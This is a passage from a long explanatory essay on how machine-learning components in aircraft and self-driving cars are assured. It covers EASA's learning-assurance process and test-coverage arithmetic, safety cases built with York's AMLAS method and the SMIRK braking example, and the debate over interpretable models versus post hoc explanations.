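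Verification starts with running the model on the test data. The developer must also show that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't change the output much. The model must be tried in fog or snow, on inputs from outside its operational design domain (ODD), and on inputs designed to fool it. If the results are poor, the team goes back to the data or the training. EASA warns that the developer may then need a new test set, because the team has used results from the old one to change the model.

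The trained model then has to run on an aircraft computer, which is usually much less powerful than the machines that trained it. Engineers convert the model and may store its numbers with less precision. They have to show that the converted model still behaves as the original did, and they repeat the test on the type of hardware the aircraft uses. DO-178C applies again here, because the finished network is software like any other.

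The last step is to review the earlier checks. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report by EASA and Daedalean on neural networks in aviation, called this independent data and learning verification. It includes rechecking whether the ODD was right and whether the data is complete and representative. Data is complete if it covers every part of the ODD, and representative if the conditions appear in realistic proportions. EASA admits that completeness is hard to judge, mainly because developers seldom have reliable information about how often each condition occurs. In most cases, EASA expects to rely on several methods and considerable expert judgement.

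### Counting the conditions a test set covers

One method EASA suggests is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the images in each. Suppose the developer of the runway detector describes the ODD with five parameters, each with four values.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | Under 1 km, 1–2 km, 2–3 km, 3–4 km |
| Light | Midday, low sun, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, haze, rain, snow |
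| Surroundings | Farmland, forest, city, coast |
| Position relative to the centreline | Far left, slightly left, slightly right, far right |

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 boxes, each a full combination such as "1–2 km, dusk, rain, city, far left". Collecting enough real images for all of them would be expensive, since few aircraft land on a coastal runway in snow at dusk. EASA's final check therefore includes the smaller target of evaluating the model on all pairs of ODD parameters. In software testing, this usually means that each value of each parameter appears at least once with each value of every other parameter. Five parameters form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 160 combinations in total.

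Covering all 160 pairs shows that the test set is not missing any single condition or any combination of two. If the detector always fails in rain at dusk, at least one test image will show it. Each image covers ten pairs, and a well-known statistical design covers all 160 with only 16 images.

Those 16 images leave out 1,008 of the 1,024 full combinations and contain only a quarter of the 640 possible combinations of three values. The detector might, for example, mistake glare on the water for a runway when a low sun shines through haze over the sea. The test would probably miss this failure.

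Covering a pair once also doesn't measure how often the detector fails there. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 95%. Showing that the rate is below 10% at the same confidence level takes 29 independent images without a failure. That comes to at least 464 images for the pairs and 29,696 for the full combinations.

A test set that covers conditions evenly also has the wrong proportions for an overall score, since a quarter of the images in this design show snow. Counting the images in each box, like answering a datasheet's questions, can reveal gaps only in the listed categories. A straight road beside the airport could confuse the detector in every box even if none of the boxes were empty. EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible image background. It separately asks for test data that covers the whole ODD to "the necessary level",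 which the developer and the regulator must agree on.

### From a safety target to a number of test images

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how a developer could justify such numbers. The example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign, and its AI component is a network that looks for the sign in camera images. Pai derives the requirements for the network from the safety target for the aircraft:

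1. The pilots should see the sign anyway, so a faulty warning counts as a "minor" failure. Aviation guidance allows one such failure in 1,000 flight hours.
2. An analysis of everything that could cause the failure gives each part of the system a share of this allowance. The sign detector may miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.
3. The network examines 12 images before the last moment at which a warning would be useful. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses it in 7 or more.
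4. If each miss is independent of the others, the detector uses up its whole allowance when the network misses the sign in 12.4% of images. Pai sets the limit at 10%, which by the same formula gives about 0.5 missed signs in 10,000.
5. The developer must then measure the miss rate precisely enough to tell 10% from 12.4%. Pai allows an error ε of 1.2 percentage points, with a probability δ of no more than 1 in 1,000 that the error is larger. The formula *n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε² gives 26,393 independent images.

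Supporters of a prescribed process want this kind of traceability. A reviewer can start from the 26,393 images, work back to the harm they are meant to prevent, and question each step. Dmitriev and colleagues, who designed the original system, derived a limit of 19% rather than 10%. Both derivations are public, so a reader can see that theirs used a different probability formula and accepted a sign after 5 detections instead of 6.

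The chain also assumes that misses are independent, a weakness Pai acknowledges. They are not independent, because the twelve images are taken moments apart and show the same sign in the same light. In an extreme case, a network might miss every image on one approach in ten and none on the other nine. It would meet the 10% limit per image, but the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai responds that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify them on realistic sequences. Verifying the limit of 2 in 10,000 directly would take about 15,000 separate encounters with a sign without a single miss. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the present requirements more optimistic than they should be.

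### Rules that are still drafts

European aviation law does not yet require learning assurance. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which would create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA describes the proposal as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so those requirements would reach aircraft through it. The group that helped draft it included the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The consultation closed in February 2026. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

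EASA (2026) still described the first notice as a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference. It is also revising the concept paper, and took comments until 12 August on a draft third issue that adds further learning methods and systems that operate with no human present (EASA, 2026). Meanwhile, EASA applies the concept paper's objectives case by case, through special conditions for individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept AI components at Levels A or B, the two with the most serious consequences.

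An international standard could make one set of evidence acceptable on both sides of the Atlantic, as DO-178C did. SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. Their draft, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, also uses the W shape and the idea of learning assurance. It treats a model and the processing of its inputs and outputs as a single unit, and adds rules for that unit between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for software and hardware. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, says the first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to Level C. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee missed its June 2026 target for publication, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*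 page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with the worked examples to follow in mid-2027.

The FAA started from individual products. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it tells applicants to use existing safety processes except where they clearly fall short, to begin with functions that can do little harm, and to keep responsibility with the designers rather than the machine. It separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and will consider learned AI first.

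The best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude, using a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at Level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the data and training procedure, and the test results, and the two agreed in writing on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a valuable pathfinder. However, Cofer works for Collins, and a function whose advice the pilot can ignore is an easy test of any method.

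### A life cycle for road-vehicle data

The International Organization for Standardization published a comparable document for car makers, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional form of standard, and supplements two older standards. One covers faults in a car's electronics and software, and the other covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation.

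ISO/PAS 8800 defines a life cycle for datasets, much like the one engineers already use for software. Developers write requirements for the dataset, then design, build, verify, validate and maintain it. Alongside these steps, they carry out a safety analysis to identify how flaws in the data could lead to hazards on the road.

The difference between verification and validation matters most here. If the requirements for the pedestrian detector call for 1,000 images of children, verification confirms that the images are there and correctly labelled. Validation checks whether the dataset serves its purpose, and could reveal that nearly all the children are standing still on pavements, although the car needs to brake for those who run into the road. Maintenance continues after the sale. If cars start to encounter many electric scooters, the developer has to return to the requirements rather than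 just add pictures. The specification leaves the manufacturer to choose the numbers and justify them.

### Whether a sound process gives a safe product

One objection is that a team could carry out every step and still build a detector that misses children. Conventional software has the same problem, since perfect traceability would only have confirmed that the braking logic at Warsaw met its specification. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on the development process over the evaluation of the finished model. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for the model's measurable properties, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

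SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA in their presentation that the draft does not rely on process alone. Developers must first assess the hazards, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above Level C. The model must also reach set levels of performance, however well the team documented its work.

Supporters can add that a regulator who wants to rely on tests of the finished product has to know how the developer made it. An inspector can't reliably tell from the finished network whether test images leaked into its training, or from the number 26,393 whether Pai's images are independent.

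That is a good reason to require process evidence, but not to treat it as sufficient, and the regulators' limits suggest that they agree. EASA would have no reason to keep networks out of Levels A and B if completing the steps established that a network was safe. Confidence in DO-178C rests partly on decades of airline service by software developed under it and its predecessors, and learning assurance has no comparable history. Its central judgements are also still unsettled. Two developers could both record that their test data covers the ODD to "the necessary level", one with 464 images and the other with 29,696, and each would have to explain to the regulator why that was enough.

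## The case for a written argument that links evidence to safety

The developer with 464 test images and the developer with 29,696 both have to explain why their number is enough. Supporters of safety cases want that explanation in writing, as the main document a manufacturer gives the regulator. In their view, a completed datasheet and a properly followed process mean little until someone argues why they make this system safe in the place it will be used. The best-known support comes from a research group at the University of York, the American standard UL 4600, and British regulators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, which have relied on safety cases for decades.

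The same component can work well in one setting and badly in another. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care are likely to die. The predictions are highly sensitive to a hospital's rules for admitting patients to intensive care, which vary with demand and the number of beds. A hospital with different rules could receive the same model, with the same accurate model card, and get poor predictions. A safety case for that hospital would have to address the difference in admission rules.

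Safety cases owe much of their standing to the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator. This made the operator responsible for showing that it had found and controlled the hazards of its own platform. Previously, operators had mainly had to comply with detailed regulations. Porter and colleagues give growing complexity as another reason industries adopted safety cases. ISO 26262, the standard for car electronics, requires one partly because so many suppliers contribute to a modern car.

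### Claims, evidence, argument and context

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for this car". The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, such as a test report, to the claim. The context is the conditions to which the claim applies, such as the operational design domain (ODD). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a bridge between what people know or assume and the claim they are investigating.

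Manufacturers usually have plenty of evidence but tend to leave out the argument that links it to safety. Suppose a test report shows that a detector found 97% of pedestrians. To conclude that the detector is safe, a reader has to accept that the test images resemble conditions on the road, that the labels are right and that 97% is enough. Whoever writes a safety case has to state and support each of these steps.

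Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), came out of the University of York in the 1990s and builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument. Rectangles contain the claims, which GSN calls goals, and circles contain references to the evidence, which it calls solutions. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. Context, assumptions and justifications sit at the side, and a small diamond marks anything that still needs support. Part of a diagram for the pedestrian detector might contain:

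- Goal: the detector misses few enough pedestrians for the car to be acceptably safe.
- Context: country roads in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h.
- Strategy: argue separately that the limit on misses is low enough and that the detector meets it.
- Sub-goal: a miss rate of 7% within 50 metres is low enough. (Diamond: no support yet.)
- Sub-goal: the detector's miss rate within 50 metres is below 7%.
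- Assumption: the test images resemble what the camera will see on the road.
- Solution: the test report.

A reviewer can see at once that nobody has justified the 7%, a gap that could easily go unnoticed among pages of test results in a long written report.

Even a complete diagram supports its top goal less conclusively than a mathematical proof supports a theorem. Porter and colleagues describe the support as defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it, which is why reviewers look for defeaters. A safety case can also make the people who write it overconfident, as the official review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft found.

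### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is York's method for learned components. Its six stages run alongside development, and the team returns to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem. At each stage, the team produces evidence and then fills in a ready-made GSN pattern to explain what that evidence supports.

In the first stage, scoping, the team works out which of the system's safety requirements the AI component must meet. These requirements don't yet mention machine learning. If another part of the system provides a backup, the component may need less assurance. The evidence from this stage is the list of requirements, together with descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role.

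In the second stage, the team turns the list into requirements it can measure on a model. Some concern performance, such as a maximum miss rate, and others concern robustness, such as recognising people in any pose. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, because some errors do more harm than others. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is much worse than misreading it as 30 mph. Experts then review the requirements or test them in a simulator, and the team keeps the results as evidence that the requirements are the right ones.

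The third stage, data management, produces the most evidence. In the fourth stage, training, the team keeps a development log of its reasons for choosing the model type, settings and software tools. The team also records how each candidate model performed on internal test data not used in training.

In the fifth stage, testers who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on verification images that the developers have never seen. They try to make it fail in realistic ways, so they look for difficult combinations of conditions that ordinary driving rarely produces. If the developers saw these images, they could fix individual failures without fixing the general weakness behind them. The evidence therefore includes both the test results and a log of how the team kept the images secret.

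In the last stage, the team installs the model in the system and tests the two together. It writes a log of erroneous behaviour, which lists the errors it expects from the model so that other parts of the system can compensate. For example, if the detector loses a pedestrian behind an obstacle for a few frames, the car can assume the pedestrian is still there. The team must also monitor whether its assumptions hold while the system is in use. If it has assured a detector only for daylight, the car needs to measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark.

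### Four tests for the data

In the data stage, AMLAS requires much of what goes into a datasheet, plus a supporting argument. The team first writes requirements for the data, then a report explaining why data that meets them would make it possible to train a safe enough model. After that, it collects the development, internal test and verification data, logs its decisions and checks the data against the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues require data good enough to make a safe model possible, but don't claim that such data guarantees one. They judge whether the data is good enough by the same four properties as Gauerhof and colleagues.

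*Relevant* data matches the place of use. For example, X-rays for a system in British hospitals should come from the types of machine those hospitals use. Data that someone else collected needs its own justification. JAAD, a public collection of road scenes, shows pedestrians in many poses but at a limited range of crossings. A developer who uses it may have to argue that the missing types of crossing don't matter on the roads where the car will drive.

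*Complete* data covers the range of conditions in the ODD. In one of the guidance's examples, a system that recognises road signs faces 16,856 combinations of sign, time of day, weather and concealment. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have gaps, and ask the developer to list them and explain why the system is still safe. Some gaps are unavoidable because the situation is too dangerous to stage, such as a small child running in front of a fast car.

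*Accurate* data has correct labels, and what counts as correct may need defining. A pedestrian's "position" is ambiguous because a body extends over an area, so the guidance suggests recording the part of the body closest to the road. How experts settle disagreements also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three specialists labelled images for eye disease. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the specialists resolved their disagreements by adjudication rather than by majority vote.

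*Balanced* data contains suitable proportions of each kind of example. The guidance criticises a DeepMind model for detecting kidney failure because 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. The right proportions are often debatable. For SMIRK, the simulated braking system, Borg and colleagues consulted Swedish statistics and found that people under 20 made up 23% of the population, 27% of pedestrian accidents and 12% of fatal ones. They based their dataset on the fatal accidents, so children make up 12.5% of it, and they included extra women for fairness. A reviewer who cares about injuries as well as deaths might want twice as many children, and can argue for that because the team recorded its reasoning.

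### From a hazard to a test result

Borg and colleagues believed in 2022 that they were the first people other than its inventors to apply AMLAS in full. The table traces one of SMIRK's two hazards, the car failing to brake for a pedestrian, to a test result. The right-hand column gives an assumption behind each link.

| Link | What SMIRK's safety case contains | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to system requirement | The car brakes if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian | Braking as hard as possible creates no new danger |
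| System to component requirement | The component recognises the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds | The radar picks up every pedestrian and predicts the collision correctly |
| Component to measurable requirement | The component misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | This rate is low enough for safety |
| Measurable to data requirement | The images show every type of pedestrian in the ODD, from all angles, at 10 to 100 metres and at up to 15 km/h | The simulator's figures look enough like real people |
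| Data requirement to test result | The component missed 3.2% | Results for the figures in the test hold for everyone else |

The first assumption is sound in SMIRK's simulated world, where there is no other traffic. On a real road, hard braking might cause a collision with the car behind, so the manufacturer would need a further argument to address that risk.

The second is more fragile. The software predicts a collision by assuming that the car and the pedestrian will keep the same speed and direction. At 70 km/h the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which is ample warning of someone already walking into its path. But the software cannot predict a collision with a child standing on the verge until the child starts to run. In one test, a late warning caused a collision with a pedestrian who started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. The AI component met its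 requirement and recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity, and SMIRK braked, but the car hit them at almost the same speed.

The third link is the weakest. SMIRK has to find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, a figure taken from an illustration by Hawkins and colleagues in the AMLAS guidance. Earlier research inspired the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked that the braking system worked with a detector of this quality, but they did not derive the limits from a safety target, whereas Pai did for the "No Entry" sign detector. AMLAS doesn't fill this gap, because it takes the acceptable level of risk as an input from the wider safety assessment.

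At the fourth link, the dataset contains only eight human figures, including one child. Three of them appear in the training data: a man in casual clothes, a man in business dress and a woman in business casual. The child appears only in the verification data. The three datasets together therefore cover every type of pedestrian in the ODD, but the training data alone does not. Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the figures separate because the simulated scenes vary so little that a test using the training figures would have been too easy.

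### SMIRK's results

Engineers from a company that had not built the network tested it on 208,884 verification images. They tested it alone and then with the safeguard, a second model that rejects anything unlike the training data.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
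| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone made too many false detections. The safeguard solved this by rejecting every pyramid that the network had mistaken for a person. In the remaining 23 false detections, the network had found a real pedestrian, in five cases a child, but drew the box inaccurately, so braking would have been right.

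However, the safeguard also rejected real pedestrians. The number missed within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, which was still within the limit. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but their figures cast doubt on this in two places.

One is the last row of the table. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the team judged the result against a limit of 3% and gave no reason for the change. The measured rate was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the required 1%.

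The other is that the extra misses were almost all of one figure. The verification images show a woman in business dress, a boy and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 13 were of the woman, 203 of the boy and 2,546 of the worker. Each figure acts out the same 616 scenarios, so about a third of the 87,000 pedestrian images within 50 metres should show the worker. That puts the miss rate for the worker at nearly 9%, over the 7% limit. The safeguard's training images showed three figures in casual and office clothes, which is probably why it rejected someone dressed for road work. The team checked the limits separately for children, whom it considered the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.8%, but it did not publish the same check for the worker.

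It's hard to tell how much this would matter on the road. Once the safeguard rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection could prevent SMIRK from braking at all. In the simulated driving tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23, including all four that featured the worker. But four successes out of four are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 53%.

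Outsiders can find these problems because Borg and colleagues published and linked the requirements, the data split and the detailed results. Someone who read only the argument would have read that the evidence satisfied every requirement. SMIRK therefore supports publishing a safety case with its evidence much more strongly than it supports relying on the argument alone.

### The rest of the system and the people around it

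AMLAS applies only to the AI component. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), now in version 1.1, provides the companion method for the whole system. York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme explains that safety depends on the complete system and its environment, so SACE provides a safety process and argument patterns for that level. For a driverless car, the hazards would include a parked van that hides a child from the camera. No improvement to the detector would remove that hazard, but the car could slow down near parked vans.

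Porter and colleagues' PRAISE method places safety within a broader ethical case. The top claim is that using the system in a given setting is ethically acceptable, which they define as meaning that none of the people affected could reasonably object. To support it, the author has to show that the system brings benefits, does no unjustified harm (which includes safety), respects people's control over their own lives, and distributes its benefits and risks fairly. Porter and colleagues intend the affected people to help write and check the case for each use.

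SMIRK's average miss rate of 3.2% satisfies the safety requirement, but its construction worker example shows that people who work on roads would bear much more of the risk than other pedestrians. Because a PRAISE case includes a claim about fairness, its author would have to justify or remove that difference.

McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, apply the same approach to an imaginary city that wants to replace its 50 diesel buses with self-driving electric vehicles. The planners compare several mixes of vehicles for people travelling alone, large families, parents with pushchairs and people with limited mobility. They tabulate the benefits, harms and effects on personal choice to decide which option is fairest. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that accidents and air quality have no common unit. A written argument can make this trade-off visible, but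 someone still has to decide how to weigh accidents against air quality.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines PRAISE, SACE and AMLAS into one argument, called Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG). In principle, a reviewer could trace a claim about fairness to pedestrians through the car's design to the labels on the training images. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy states that regulators and government bodies already use and recommend AMLAS and SACE, though it is describing its own methods.

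Developers of general-purpose AI models have also borrowed the safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists sixteen arguments they might use and rates each for practicality, strength and how well it would work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that leading developers now include safety cases in their safety policies. The method does not fit these models well, however, because a traditional safety case starts from a precise specification, whereas developers discover many of a general-purpose model's abilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues add that a company may build a product on another firm's model, which that firm can update without notice. After such an update, the safety case would describe a model that the product no longer uses.

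### Safety cases in the rules for self-driving vehicles

Safety cases also have a growing role in standards and laws for self-driving vehicles. These rules would cover the pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi, but not in a car where it only assists a human driver.

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard, first published in 2020, whose third edition appeared in 2023. It requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case covering the vehicle's whole life and to have it independently assessed. It contains long lists of hazards and other topics for the developer to consider, which give the safety case some of the strengths of a standard form by making omissions less likely. It doesn't prescribe particular road tests or set a maximum accident rate. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when events on the road contradict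 a claim in the safety case.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company has to take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and giving the authorities false safety information, or withholding safety information from them, can be a crime. The Act leaves much of the detail about evidence to later regulations. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, had recommended that companies submit a safety case with their application. The government plans to have the full scheme operating in the second half of 2027. The phrase "careful and competent" sets no numerical threshold, so a company whose taxi relies on the pedestrian detector would still have to argue for its own equivalent of SMIRK's 7%.

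A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems would bring safety cases into international vehicle approval. It would require a manufacturer to submit a safety case, pass an audit of how it manages safety, have the vehicle tested on tracks and public roads, and report on the vehicle's performance in use. The UN's expert group on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which scheduled a vote for June. New UN vehicle regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so manufacturers could not expect to use this one before about the start of 2027.

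## The case for models whose reasoning people can inspect

SMIRK's safety case is complete and public, but reading all of it would not enable someone to work out how the network tells a person from a traffic cone. Some researchers regard this as the most serious gap. They argue that records, procedures and arguments about a model can't replace understanding the model itself, and that engineers should use models whose reasoning people can inspect where lives are at stake.

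SMIRK also shows how reading a system's rules can reveal its failures. Engineers wrote its collision predictor as rules, so a reviewer could foresee its late warnings for running children without testing it. The high miss rate for the construction worker came from a learned safeguard, which had no such rules to read. Outsiders could find it only because the test images happened to include a construction worker.

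### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of interpretable models, whose form designers restrict, for example to a few rules, so that people can follow how they reach their outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, contrasts them with black boxes, which are models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that their owners keep secret. A post hoc explanation adds a simpler account of a black box's behaviour without changing the model. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, call a system explainable if its output comes with something in the form of an explanation, so a system can meet their definition even if nobody can follow how it works.

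Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. On data from one Florida county, a machine-learning program found three rules that predicted arrests about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. A defence lawyer can check these rules against the file in a minute, object to the use of sex, and notice that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks have a 1% chance of getting each of 130 entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

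Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation of a black box wouldn't solve the problem, because it has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box exactly, it could replace it. If it matches in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user can't tell which. An explanation can also predict the outputs well and still give the wrong reasons. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin replies that a formula using only age and criminal record could produce the same pattern, because both are correlated with race in the data.

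Many engineers accept black boxes because they expect a readable model to be less accurate, and Gyevnar and colleagues say that it usually is. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data. More generally, Rudin suggests that a limited dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple, readable one.

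In these examples, each data entry means something, such as an age or a number of arrests. A single pixel in a camera image means almost nothing, so a few rules about pixels cannot find pedestrians. For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and add up the similarities. One such network identifies a sparrow by matching its head, throat and feathers to stored examples, and is about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from. In a pedestrian detector, this design might show an engineer that the closest match for a crouching child was a dustbin. It would not show why the two matched, because ordinary neural network layers still calculate the similarity. Naming a bird is also a different task from finding every pedestrian within 50 metres. Rudin's case is therefore much stronger for risk scores than for cameras.

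One of Rudin's policy proposals would still be useful for cameras. It would require companies that sell a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The maker of the detector would then have to test a prototype network on the same images, and a regulator could see how much less accurate, if at all, the prototype network was.

The engineering argument for inspection is strongest where the test data shares the flaws of the training data. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. The word can help a network guess the diagnosis if hospitals use portable machines mainly for very ill patients. Like the scanner and the ruler in the FDA's examples, it is a shortcut, and a network that relied on it would still do well in tests at the same hospitals. Rudin says that an interpretable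 model would have revealed the problem, but concedes that a post hoc explanation would have too.

### Two explanations of one missed child

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, counted 33 explanation methods in the studies they reviewed. Most were feature-attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input influenced the output. One of the simplest is occlusion, in which a program covers part of an image, runs the network again and records how the score changes.

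In an invented example, the pedestrian detector gives a child on a crossing a score of 0.42, but the brake controller needs 0.50, so the car doesn't brake. An engineer then covers one part of the image at a time with a grey patch.

| Part covered | Score for the child | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 | |
| Head and shoulders | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| Legs | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Crossing stripes | 0.17 | −0.25 |
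| Parked van | 0.47 | +0.05 |
| Sky | 0.42 | 0 |

Covering the crossing's stripes in the image lowers the network's detection score more than covering the child's head. The network may have learned that people tend to be on crossings, and could therefore be worse at detecting a child who steps out between parked cars. Ordinary testing would not reveal this if most of the pedestrians in the test set were also on crossings.

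The table doesn't prove it, however. The network may never have seen a grey rectangle on a road, so the patch itself could have caused part of the drop. Covering one part at a time can also hide an influence. If either the head or the legs were enough for a detection, covering only one would change little, and both would look unimportant. The result also comes from a single image.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have reversed the outcome. In a simulator, the engineer could keep the rest of the scene fixed and increase the child's height from 1.10 metres until the score reached 0.50, say at 1.25 metres. Brightening the scene by 30% might have the same effect, in which case both explanations would be true of the network without either identifying a single cause. To decide which change is smaller, the engineer would need a common scale for height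 and brightness. If the program may alter any pixel, the smallest change is often a faint pattern that people wouldn't notice, which gives the engineer little help in fixing the detector.

Both methods measure the detector's own responses instead of building an approximate copy of it, so Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to what people infer from the measurements. Rudin shows two heat maps (images coloured to mark the influential areas) for a photograph of a dog. The maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. They show which parts of the photograph influenced the network, but not how it used them.

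These results give engineers good ideas to test. The next step is to erase the stripes from several hundred test images and measure the miss rate again. If the rate rises sharply, the engineers have found a fault and know which images to collect.

An accident investigator could use the same methods, but only with the exact image and model version. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2023), a report from a European standards body, recommends that systems collect evidence of the data behind their actions as they run, but warns that recording every decision in detail could overload them. Even with a perfect record, the counterfactual would show only that the network would have detected a taller child. The investigator would also need the braking distance to know whether the car could have stopped, and the developers' decision log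 to learn why the training data contained so few children.

Neither method helps the driver while driving. At 60 km/h the car travels about 17 metres every second, which leaves no time to study a heat map. Even with more time, the driver would get no explanation when the detector misses a child, because there is no detection to explain. An early warning that the detector is unreliable in the current light would help the driver more.

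### The case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have never had to understand why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. They have also harmed patients by following theories that seemed to make sense. London concludes that regulators should ask for solid evidence that a system is accurate at a defined task, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can hurt patients. If an explainable detector missed 6% of pedestrians and an opaque one missed 3%, anyone who chose the explainable one would have to justify twice as many misses.

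Rudin would answer that engineers seldom have to choose between accuracy and readability, since a careful team can usually build a readable model that is just as accurate. Whether that is true is a factual question, and the answer probably differs between court records and camera images. London's comparison with drugs is also weak because aspirin acts on much the same body chemistry in every hospital, while the clue the X-ray network relies on would disappear as soon as a hospital changed the labels on its images. London does ask for tests that match the intended use, but the testers have to know which differences between hospitals matter, and inspecting the model is one way to find out.

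Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations, but instead of her remedy they recommend thorough testing, including on data from other institutions. A heat map may highlight part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess what in that area affected the model's output, and will tend to assume it was what a doctor would have looked for. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that, according to Ghassemi's research, people find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

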